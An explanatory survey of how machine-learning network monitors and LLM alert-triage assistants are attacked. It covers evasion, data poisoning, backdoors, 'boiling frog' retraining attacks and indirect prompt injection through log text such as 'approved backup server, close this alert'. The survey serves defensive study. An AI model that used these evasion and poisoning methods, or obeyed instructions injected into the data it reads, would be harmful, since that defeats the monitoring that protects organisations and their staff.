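# Security Standards for AI Models That Monitor Networks

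## What AI does in network monitoring and how it can be attacked

Organisations use AI models to help detect attacks and diagnose faults in their computer networks. These monitoring models read network traffic, logs, alerts or requests. Some are small classifiers that score one connection at a time. Others are large language models that read an alert, look up related records and suggest a response. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021) dates the first proposals to use neural networks for network monitoring to the early 1990s.

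Security standards for such models are attempts to specify what a model should withstand and how to check that it does. A standard is a published, agreed set of requirements or specifications, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Guidance is advice that nobody has to follow, whereas a law binds everyone within its scope. Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or a third party, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Certification is a third party's written confirmation, after such a check, that it does.

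The US government's guidance manual on intrusion detection is old. Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST circulated a revised draft in 2012 but never finished it. In July 2022, the agency explained that the comments it had gathered no longer fitted the technology or the threats, and promised to announce when work on new guidance began.

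### One connection, from packets to a proposed response

Suppose malware on a laptop in an accounts office opens a connection at three in the morning and uploads a folder of invoices to a server the attacker controls. The upload leaves the building as thousands of packets. Recording and reading every packet on a busy network takes a lot of storage and computing power, so a router or probe usually summarizes the upload's packets in a flow record.

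*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the "5-tuple" of source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A flow defined this way covers one direction of a conversation, so an upload and the server's replies make two flows. A metering process timestamps and counts the packets, then writes a record of the shared properties and measurements such as the total number of bytes. An exporting process sends the record to a collector. The specification is a standard in the sense given above. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications, issued it as the consensus of its members after public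 review, so that a collector can read records from many different devices.

The theft of the invoices is now one line of data that lists the laptop, the server, the port (443), the amount sent (40 megabytes) and the duration (seven minutes), but does not contain the invoices themselves.

An intrusion detection system reads the line next. This software inspects network traffic and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. It can use signature detection, comparing activity with a list of known threats. If the server's address is on the list, the system raises an alert. Musser and Garriott say this method is fast and raises few false alarms, but it offers little protection against anything new, such as a server the attacker rented last week.

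Supervised classification replaces the hand-written list of attack signatures with a model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless traffic. The model scores new traffic and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. No human has to write the rules, but the model shares the weakness of signatures because it still detects attacks by their resemblance to past ones. Musser and Garriott cite a 2018 review of several dozen experiments in which deep learning was not reliably more accurate than decades-old techniques.

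Published accuracy figures for such classifiers also deserve suspicion. Schrötter and Schnor, of the University of Potsdam, rebuilt one neural detector for internet-connected devices and tested it on new traffic they had recorded in the same environment, with the same attacks and tools. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 54%, and a signature system with a minimal setup did better. They describe the work in *Network Attack Detection and Defense* (Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues), the report of an October 2023 research seminar. This is a single replication, but they had also surveyed 20 papers on such detectors and found that the new models had not been properly compared with signature systems.

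An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so a 40-megabyte transfer at three in the morning stands out if the laptop has never made one before. The method can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen, but normal activity is hard to define. Too strict a definition gives staff more alerts than they can handle, and too loose a one misses attacks. Normal activity also changes, as Musser and Garriott note it did in 2020, when millions of employees suddenly began to work from home. Many organisations therefore use anomaly detection only as a complement to other methods, and Robin Sommer of the security company Corelight told the 2023 seminar that AI for finding novel attacks had not been widely adopted in real deployments.

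When the detector raises an alert, the alert goes to a log platform called a SIEM (security information and event management), which also holds login records, web server logs and alerts from other tools. Analysts in a security operations centre work through the queue, starting with triage, in which they either close an alert or escalate it to someone more senior. Language models are now used for triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on automated screening and treats generative models as a separate stage, after the filtering, triage and correlation of alerts. One design, *CORTEX* (2025), divides the job among several language-model agents. One picks a line of investigation, others query the log platform and outside threat information, and a last one weighs the evidence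 and writes the decision. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test bench for agents of this type, in which each agent starts with a single alert and has to search a live log platform for further evidence, much as a human analyst would.

For the accounts laptop, such an assistant might pull up the flow records, see that nobody was logged in at the time, write "probable data theft" and propose disconnecting the laptop from the network. Depending on the setup, either a person approves the disconnection or the system does it automatically.

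### Where an attacker can write to the pipeline

The malware's operator has influenced nearly every stage of this process, most obviously the traffic. The operator chooses the destination, timing, port and size of each transfer, and can send the invoices in small pieces during office hours. This is evasion, which means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, points out that methods developed on images often produce infeasible results in security applications, because altered traffic must still function as traffic. There is therefore a distinction between feature space, the numbers a model computes from traffic, and traffic space, the packets an attacker can really send, since numbers that would fool the model are useless to an attacker if no sequence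 of packets produces them.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model learns. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants. An anomaly detector that relearns its baseline every month from the network's own traffic will also learn from the malware's traffic, so an attacker who raises the nightly volume gradually may shift what counts as normal. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* listed this danger among the drawbacks of anomaly detection in 2000, six years before researchers published the first poisoning attacks on security software. Supervised classifiers are harder for an outsider to poison, because an outsider can send traffic but usually can't control how it is labeled. Attacks under that restriction are still possible, and the NIST catalogue has a separate entry for them, "clean-label"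 poisoning.

Some ways of training a model give attackers more opportunities. At the 2023 seminar, Nicolas Kourtellis of the telecoms company Telefónica described a plan to train models for telecom networks on customers' own devices. In this technique, called federated learning, each device keeps its private data and sends back changes to the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues write that model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters, is most prevalent in federated learning.

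A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a model that makes it err only when a chosen pattern is present. Ordinary tests miss the rule because the model performs well on ordinary traffic. The attacker must plant the rule during training and later show the model the pattern. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other class of attack in the literature requires control of both training data and test data. Getting both is difficult for many uses of AI, but much less so when a monitor retrains on live traffic, since the same outsider may be able to send packets on both occasions. Someone in the supply chain, such as a contractor who trains the model or a person who alters the training code, can plant the rule without sending a packet.

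Logs contain a lot of text that strangers chose, such as the user name typed in a failed login, the web address a visitor requested and the name a device reports for itself. A language model that summarises an alert processes that text, and if it includes "approved backup server, close this alert", the model may treat it as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in data the model was asked to process and not in the user's request. It works because the application joins untrusted input to instructions from a more trusted author, and the model receives both as one text. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2023, says that no failsafe measure would remove the risk. It advises putting fixed rules around the model so that it cannot take a damaging action even when prompted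 to.

Operators of most software can reduce its exposure to attack by restricting input, as when a company limits its chatbot to staff. A model that monitors a network has to read hostile traffic, because a detector that refused suspicious packets would miss the attacks it is meant to find. Its operator cannot control who sends packets, but can still protect the training data, vet any model it buys, and limit what an assistant may do on its own.

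### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much knowledge they assume the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. Few real intruders know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues justify studying these attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure overstates what attackers can do on a live network, where they receive no score and may see only that a connection has dropped.

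An attacker can build a substitute model and practise on it, because an attack that works on one model often works on another trained for the same task. Researchers used this method to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. Many cases fall between full knowledge of a model and none, and the literature calls these gray-box. For instance, an attacker may know which features a model uses without knowing the model itself. If a detector works from flow records, the public specification for those records already gives a fair idea of what the features could be.

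The Proofpoint case was a demonstration, and it is less clear how far real criminals go to such trouble. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples for which the detector's results were uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods common in research papers.

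### Why most alerts are false

The rarity of malicious traffic also helps attackers, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a network might have 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and has a false positive rate (the share of harmless flows flagged) of 0.1%, it raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day. About 1% of the alerts are real.

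The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alert,

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)].

Because P(I) is only 1 in 100,000 here, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect detection would add one true alert a day and leave the share of real alerts at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise that share to about 9%, and raising it to half would require a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 100,000. Axelsson did the same calculation for a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alerts were real even if the detector missed nothing. At 1 in 100,000, the share rose to 66%, and it dropped only to 58% when the detector missed three intrusions in ten.

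The term "false positive rate" causes confusion because many writers use it for the share of alerts that are false. *CORTEX* cites research that puts this share near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. In the example above, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless flows produces the first figure. The two figures probably differ partly because the sources define "alert" and "false" differently, so neither applies everywhere.

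An intruder who wants to hide may therefore not need to evade the detector. At five minutes an alert, the day's 10,099 alerts would take about 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts. No ordinary team has that many, so people skim the alerts, or raise the threshold and accept more misses. The intruder's alert only has to resemble the 99 false ones around it. Axelsson recalls an old observation about burglar alarms, that the time to break in is during normal working hours, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

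An attacker can also flood the alert queue. In the example, ten thousand extra flows built to trigger alerts would double the analysts' load while increasing traffic by only 0.1%, and the attacker could steal data while the analysts work through them. Using a language model for triage makes reading each alert far less work, but any alert it reads may contain text that the attacker wrote. Dietrich and colleagues also raise the risk that attackers could deliberately trigger automatic responses to cause harm. For example, if the system isolates any machine that appears to be stealing data, an intruder could get the payroll server taken offline by making it appear to do so.

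## 2006–2012: the first attacks on detectors that learn

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next) spread faster than analysts could write signatures for them. Researchers hoped that software could learn to detect new worms without an analyst. An anomaly detector might catch a worm nobody had seen before. A signature generator would collect samples of a new worm, find the bytes they had in common and turn those bytes into a signature.

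In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues accepted the case for detectors that learn but asked what happens when an intruder supplies part of the training data. Three other papers that year described attacks on particular systems.

### Misleading the signature generators

Two of the three took on Polygraph, a signature generator that James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song had presented in 2005. Polygraph was built for polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their bytes afresh in every copy. A few bytes have to stay the same, because they trigger the flaw in the victim's software, and Polygraph tries to find them. It compares a pool of suspicious flows with a pool of innocuous ones and looks for strings that are common in the first and rare in the second. (A flow here includes the contents of its packets, which ordinary flow records leave out.)

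Polygraph can build three types of signature from these strings. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all the strings, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in a certain order. A Bayes signature gives each string a score and matches when the total passes a threshold. Some harmless flows always end up in the suspicious pool by mistake, but the Polygraph paper reports that the system still worked when they made up 80% of the pool.

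*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that adds noise to the traffic used to generate signatures. Each time the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a fake flow, which lacks the exploit bytes but shares some random strings with the real attack. Polygraph, a signature generator, separates worms from noise by grouping flows whose common strings would cause the fewest false positives. Two copies of the worm share only the short exploit bytes, whereas a worm and its own fake share longer strings that almost never occur in ordinary traffic. Polygraph therefore tends to group each worm with its fake, and the resulting signature matches only that pair.

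Perdisci and colleagues used a different method against Bayes signatures. They chose two strings common in ordinary traffic, one of which, "Firefox/0.10.1", appeared in 12.2% of ordinary web requests at the time. They cut both strings into overlapping nine-character pieces and scattered the pieces through the fake flows, so that Polygraph gave every piece a score. A harmless request from a Firefox user contains every piece of the Firefox string, so its total score is higher than the worm's. With one fake flow per worm, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless flows.

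Polygraph's code was not public, so the team wrote its own version and tested it with a simulated worm and about 100,000 recorded web requests. The attack fully succeeded only if it spoiled all three signature types at once. With one fake per worm (50% noise), it did so in 44% of runs using one pair of strings and 20% using another. With two fakes per worm, the success rates were 62% and 85%. The paper concludes that 50% noise could defeat Polygraph more than half the time, but its results support this only for most of the signature types considered separately. Still, two fakes per worm is 67% noise, well under the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate.

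A stricter filter on the suspicious pool would stop this attack. For example, a defender could run the vulnerable server under close observation and keep only the flows that hijack it. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) then attacked their own system in a way that gets past even a perfect filter. Every sample in the pool is a real worm with the correct label, but it carries extra strings it doesn't need.

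Their example was an exploit for a small web server, which needed 800 bytes of padding to work. They replaced the padding with 400 two-byte strings. In the version they call a dropped red herring, the first worms carry all 400 strings, so the conjunction signature requires all 400. The worm then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new copy until the learner has collected a fresh sample and issued an update, at which point the worm leaves out another. A simpler version doesn't need to know when updates come out. Each copy includes each string with probability p. If there are α strings and the learner has s samples, about αp^s strings appear in every sample by chance and enter the signature, and the expected miss rate is

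F(s) = 1 − p^(αp^s).

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, a learner with 100 samples still misses about 70% of worms.

Newsome and colleagues also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a learner monitoring 1,000 addresses. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had a correct signature, while a worm that dropped its red herrings one by one infected 330,000. The researchers assumed that every new signature reached every machine instantly, which favoured the defender.

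The victim, however, was a research prototype, and Newsome and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet deployed an automatic signature generator widely. Design details also mattered a lot. Hamsa, a rival system, stops adding strings once a signature is specific enough, and it missed only 5% of worms in the 100-sample case above. Newsome and colleagues still doubted that comparing bytes would ever be enough. They recommended watching the vulnerable program as the attack runs to see which bytes cause the damage.

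### Blending in with normal traffic

Anomaly detectors should have been a good defence against polymorphic worms, because scrambling a worm makes its copies differ from each other without making them look like normal traffic. PAYL, a detector by Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo, recorded how often each byte value appeared in normal traffic for each port and packet length, then flagged packets whose byte frequencies were far from that profile. Web requests are mostly printable text, while attack code is full of unprintable bytes, so their byte frequencies differ clearly.

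*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) shows how to make an attack packet's byte frequencies match those of normal traffic. The attacker already controls a machine that regularly communicates with the target, and knows what kind of detector the target uses. The attacker records some of the normal traffic and builds a copy of PAYL's profile from it. The attacker then replaces each byte of the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, roughly matching bytes by frequency rank, and pads the packet with more ordinary bytes until the frequencies fit. A short piece of code in the packet reverses the substitution once it reaches the victim.

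The test used 15 days of web traffic to a university department. PAYL trained on 14 of those days, which contained more than four million packets. The attacker needed 8 to 40 packets to build a stable copy of the profile, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL. When PAYL was set to flag one in 1,000 normal packets, a single blended packet of 1,460 bytes got through. Even when it was set to flag one in ten, the attack succeeded if the attacker spread it over five packets of 730 bytes. No security team could work with that setting, since even a 0.1% false positive rate produces many false alerts.

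A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes did only slightly better. It gave the attack packets higher anomaly scores, but it also gave normal packets higher scores, so its threshold had to go up too. Fogla and colleagues suggested a detector that the attacker would find harder to copy. It would count pairs of bytes separated by a gap, whose length it would choose at random before training. Several such models with different gaps would be harder still to evade at once, though each would add computation. They had only preliminary results.

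PAYL was weak because it measured little about a packet except its byte frequencies. Attackers could change much of a packet to match the byte frequencies of normal traffic while keeping the attack working. Fogla and colleagues thought other detectors based on simple packet statistics had the same problem.

### A classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in three ways. The first is by influence. A causative attack alters what the model learns, while in an exploratory attack the attacker leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the model already makes. The second is by type of harm. An integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless. The third is by how specific the attacker's aim is, which ranges from getting one particular intrusion past the detector to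 getting any intrusion past it. Combining the first two distinctions gives four types of attack, which include the attacks described above.

| | Integrity: an intrusion passes as normal | Availability: errors make the detector unusable |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | A worm carries red herrings, so the signature misses later copies | Fragments of common strings make the signature flag ordinary web requests |
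| **Exploratory** | A blended attack matches the normal byte frequencies | An attacker finds harmless traffic that sets off alerts and sends a lot of it |

Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, and data poisoning is a causative one. The grid is useful mainly because exploratory and causative attacks call for different defences. Keeping the detector's features secret may slow down an attacker probing it, but does little against poisoned training data.

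The paper presented its defences as speculative. One was regularisation, a standard technique that penalises complicated models and so limits how much a few odd samples can change the result. Another was to add some randomness to the boundary between normal and abnormal, so that an attacker cannot be sure when a particular intrusion will pass. In a third, the operator keeps a set of known intrusions and close variants, runs them past the detector after each retraining, and treats a jump in misses as a sign of tampering. This would catch a poisoner who had damaged the detector broadly, but it could miss one who had opened a gap for a single attack that resembles nothing in the set.

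All of these defenses have drawbacks. For example, a model that relies more on prior knowledge is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but it also adapts less to real changes in the network. In *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the same scheme to survey the field and to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

### Poisoning a detector with junk traffic

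Worm signatures depend on the contents of packets, but operators of a backbone, the high-capacity links that join the parts of a large network, usually watch traffic volumes. In 2004 Anukool Lakhina and colleagues proposed detecting unusual volumes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) targeted this detector.

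The detector measures the traffic on every link at regular intervals. Each set of measurements is a list of numbers y, one per link, from which it subtracts the averages. Traffic on different links rises and falls together through the day and the week, so a few principal components describe most of the variation. If the columns of a matrix P hold those components, then PPᵀy is the part of the measurements that normal patterns explain, and the detector raises an alarm when the remainder is too large:

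‖y − PPᵀy‖² > threshold.

A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic, adding more volume along one route than the daily pattern explains. The unexplained remainder grows and sets off the alarm.

An example with two links shows how an attacker can interfere. Suppose the traffic on links A and B always rises and falls together, with a standard deviation of 10 megabits per second on each. The main component then points halfway between the two links, at 45 degrees, and a flood that adds 50 megabits per second to link A alone leaves a remainder of about 35. If the attacker sends random amounts of junk over link A during training, also with a standard deviation of 10, link A often varies on its own and the component tilts towards it, to about 32 degrees. The same flood now leaves a remainder of 26. If the standard deviation of the junk is 20, the remainder drops to about 11.

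The junk also leaves more unexplained variation in the training data, which raises any threshold set from that data. The attack therefore produces a smaller signal and must cross a higher threshold to be detected. The junk has to vary to have either effect, because the detector subtracts the average before it computes the components.

Junk on this scale might itself set off an alarm, and a careful operator would leave flagged traffic out of the next round of training. The attacker can avoid this by increasing the junk gradually. In the first week, the amount is too small to trigger an alarm, so it goes into the training data, and the retrained detector tolerates slightly more odd behaviour on link A. In the second week, the attacker sends slightly more, which the retrained detector accepts although the original might not have. Each retraining allows a further increase. Rubinstein and colleagues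 called this the boiling frog attack, after the fable of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up gradually. Each week may look much like the one before, so comparing each new model with the last will not reliably reveal the attack.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of junk traffic greatly increased an attacker's chance of hiding a later denial-of-service attack. Adding more principal components to the model did not help. They defended against the poisoning by changing how the detector finds the components. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which squares each departure from the average, so a few extreme measurements can greatly change the result. The replacement used a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which kept a much better balance between misses and false positives. But such robust statistics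 depend on most of the data being sound, so they offer less protection on a quiet link, where an attacker might generate most of the traffic.

### What it costs to move the centre

Researchers worked out how much traffic an attacker needs to poison a centroid detector, a very simple type of anomaly detector. It turns each event into a point in feature space, averages n past points to get a centre, and flags any new point more than a distance r from that centre. Its online form updates the centre after every event it accepts.

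Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion well outside this radius. The best method is to send events on the edge of the accepted region, at the point nearest the intrusion. Each time the detector accepts one, its centre and edge move slightly towards the intrusion, and the attacker places the next event on the new edge. Once the centre has moved by D, the detector will accept an intrusion at a distance of D + r from the original centre.

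If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, the first attack point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on, each a little less than the last. After i attack points the total is

D = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n),

and solving for i gives the cost of the attack:

i ≈ n × (exp(D/r) − 1).

Barreno and colleagues had already published this bound in 2006, and it looked reassuring, because the cost grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave another proof and then pointed out the catch. A detector that never forgets also becomes steadily worse at adjusting to real changes in the network, which is the reason for retraining it in the first place. Practical detectors use a fixed window of n points and discard one whenever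 they add one. If the discarded point sits at the centre, each attack point moves the centre by r/n however long the attack has been going on, so

i = n × D/r.

With n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

| Distance to move the centre | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | about 650 | 500 |
| r | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
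| 5r | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

A long memory is therefore a strong defence against intrusions that look very unusual, but a weak one against those that start close to the boundary. A sensible attacker would combine evasion with poisoning, first disguising the intrusion so that the boundary has to shift only slightly.

Kloft and Laskov also examined whether it matters which point is discarded. Discarding one at random gives the same result on average. They treat discarding the oldest point as roughly equivalent, though this may underestimate the attack, because the oldest points lie behind the moving centre and losing them pushes it further forward. They had more hope for discarding the point nearest to the new one, since this should preserve the variety of the old data. In simulations with a window of 100 points, however, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points.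 It moved faster as the number of features grew, and with many features this rule did worse than discarding the centre.

What did help was limiting the attacker's share of the traffic. The figures above assume that every new point comes from the attacker, but on a real network genuine traffic keeps pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, each new point moves the centre forward by νr/n on average and back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

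D = r × ν/(1 − ν),

and the centre then stops moving on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can shift it by only about a ninth of the radius. Moving it by 2r would take two thirds of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all genuine points. Kloft and Laskov dropped that assumption in a further analysis, in which the operator stops the learning when false positives rise too far, and found that this too restricts the attacker. Their experiments on real web traffic and exploits supported the bounds.

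These results suggest some rules for retraining. A longer window increases the effort needed for poisoning in direct proportion to its length, but slows adaptation. Limiting how much any one source can contribute to the training data does more, since it can make some shifts impossible regardless of effort. But the limit has to apply to the data behind each profile. Malware on an accounts laptop may produce a tiny fraction of a company's traffic but 90% of what that laptop sends at night. If the detector keeps a separate night-time profile for each machine, ν is 0.9 and the centre can move by nine times the radius. Pausing learning when false positives rise is also sensible, but an attacker can then stop the detector from adapting by deliberately causing false alarms.

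The calculations cover only one simple detector and assume a worst case in which the attacker always knows the state of the model. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption on the grounds that someone who can observe the same traffic can train much the same model. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended this work to a more complex model, a widely used type of supervised classifier. According to the paper, attackers usually cannot edit a training database but can often add to it, because defenders collect malware samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks.

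### Why few networks used these detectors

Hardly any of the detectors in this research protected a real network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had published on anomaly detection for years, and machine learning had succeeded commercially in areas such as spam filtering and product recommendation, but network operators still relied mostly on signatures.

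Their explanation starts with the task. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, and its examples never cover all of that traffic. Mistakes also do more harm than in product recommendation, where a shop that suggests the wrong book loses very little.

Network traffic is also far more varied than outsiders tend to expect. Volumes and connection lengths swing widely on a healthy network, so unusual events happen all the time and are mostly harmless. When a detector correctly flags something unusual, the analyst still has to find out what it means. An alert that a laptop has sent ten times its normal volume could mean data theft or a backup. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap, and thought that researchers often left it to operators.

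Finally, new detectors were hard to evaluate. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely share it, and many researchers tested on public datasets that were about a decade old. All these obstacles remain even if no attacker tries to fool the detector. Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning in intrusion detection, but they advised researchers to begin with a specific kind of attack, explain why the chosen features should reveal it, and examine what the detector had learned before reporting its accuracy.

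## 2013–2026: altered traffic and backdoored classifiers

The 2006 attack on PAYL worked because Fogla and colleagues knew what PAYL measured. In 2013 researchers published a more general method that calculates a disguise and works on many kinds of classifier.

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Battista Biggio and colleagues described how an attacker could alter an input to evade a classifier. They calculated how each possible change would affect the classifier's score, then repeatedly made changes that lowered it. One of their targets was a detector of malicious PDF files. Removing content could break such a file, so they let the attack only add content. In the same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers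 working on network monitoring later borrowed many methods from work on images, and often left out restrictions like the one Biggio's team put on PDF files.

### The cheapest change that works

Let x be the list of numbers that a detector computes from a malicious connection, and f the model that classifies it. The attacker looks for a new list x′ that solves this problem:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "benign" and the attack still working.

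Altering traffic to evade a classifier can take an intruder time, money and bandwidth. For example, someone stealing invoices from an accounts laptop could send them in small pieces, but might have to wait a week to get them all. Researchers usually measure how much the numbers describing the traffic change instead, because this is easy to compute. Many also don't require the altered attack to still work, because checking this would mean sending real traffic.

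Two methods of solving the simplified problem appear in most of the research. Both turn the training process around. A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, L, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses the gradient once:

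x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here y is the correct label, "attack", and ε is the largest change allowed to any feature. The sign function keeps only the direction of each part of the gradient, so every feature that affects the loss moves up or down by ε.

Small changes add up when a model has many features. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 40 features by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 and adds the results. For one attack, the total is 2, which the detector converts to an 88% probability that the traffic is malicious. If ε is 0.1, shifting a feature by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the total by 0.05, so shifting all 40 lowers it by 2. The total is then zero, and the probability falls to 50%.

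Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps of size α. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))].

Π is a correction that pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. FGSM calculates the best direction once, whereas PGD recalculates it after every step and so works better when the boundary is curved. PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM under the same limit, so a weaker result may mean that PGD was run badly. Even if a well-run PGD attack fails, another attack might succeed. Only a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee for every input within a stated distance, can rule that out.

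FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradient, but an outsider cannot see it, and a decision tree does not have one. The usual workaround is to run either method against a substitute neural network and try the resulting inputs on the real detector. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between harmless and malicious inputs.

### Numbers that no packets produce

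Suppose malware sends ten packets of 1,000 bytes each, and the detector's features include the mean packet size. An attacker using a gradient method might find that the flow would pass if the mean were 530 bytes and everything else stayed the same. No such flow can exist, because ten packets averaging 530 bytes total 5,300 bytes, not 10,000. The attacker can bring the mean to 530 by adding ten packets of 60 bytes, but the flow then has 20 packets and 10,600 bytes, and may last longer. If the detector also uses those features, doubling the packet count could raise the malware score more than reducing the mean lowers it.

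Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues called these knock-on effects "side-effect features" in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). Their "problem space" covers traffic space and its equivalents for other real objects, such as programs. They asked anyone who claims a realistic attack to state which changes the attacker can make, and to show that the altered object keeps its malicious function, looks plausible, and withstands any cleaning the defender does before the model processes it. In the case of the stolen invoices, the attacker can add delays and padding, but the files must still arrive intact. A disguise that relies on malformed packets fails if a firewall drops them. Their experiments used Android malware, so the paper gives network researchers a checklist but no measurements for network traffic.

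Rescaling features can hide the fact that a small change would break the traffic. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested changes as small as ε = 0.01. They had divided each feature by its standard deviation, so this limit was a hundredth of a standard deviation. One of those features was the destination port. If port numbers in the data have a standard deviation of 20,000, a change of 0.01 is 200 ports, and traffic meant for a web server on port 443 would go to port 643, where nothing is likely to be listening. They also encoded the protocol as a whole number, so a change this small would produce a fraction that matches no protocol. Raj and colleagues concede that all their attacks would produce broken packets.

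Feature-space tests can also make a detector look safer than it is. Raj and colleagues describe an attack with full knowledge of the model as an upper bound on its vulnerability, but the bound holds only for changes smaller than ε, and real intruders have no such limit. Someone scanning a network for open ports can simply wait a minute between probes, which slows the scan but may move the timing features by many standard deviations.

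### Attacks made from delays, padding and extra packets

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2021), Dongqi Han and colleagues altered the traffic itself. Their tool changed the gaps between malicious packets and inserted extra ones, searching for a combination that brought the features close to those of harmless traffic. The attacker knew which features the detector used in some tests but not in others. One target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) cite evasion rates above 97% for this work, and a defence by Han's team that roughly halved them. Such results are stronger evidence than tests that only alter lists of features, because an attacker could send the altered packets.

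A simpler attack needs no gradient. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sorted 13 features of a flow by whether an attacker can change them directly, indirectly or not at all. The attacker controls the duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Total packets, total bytes and the packet rates depend on those. The researchers treated the victim's replies, the ports and the protocol as fixed.

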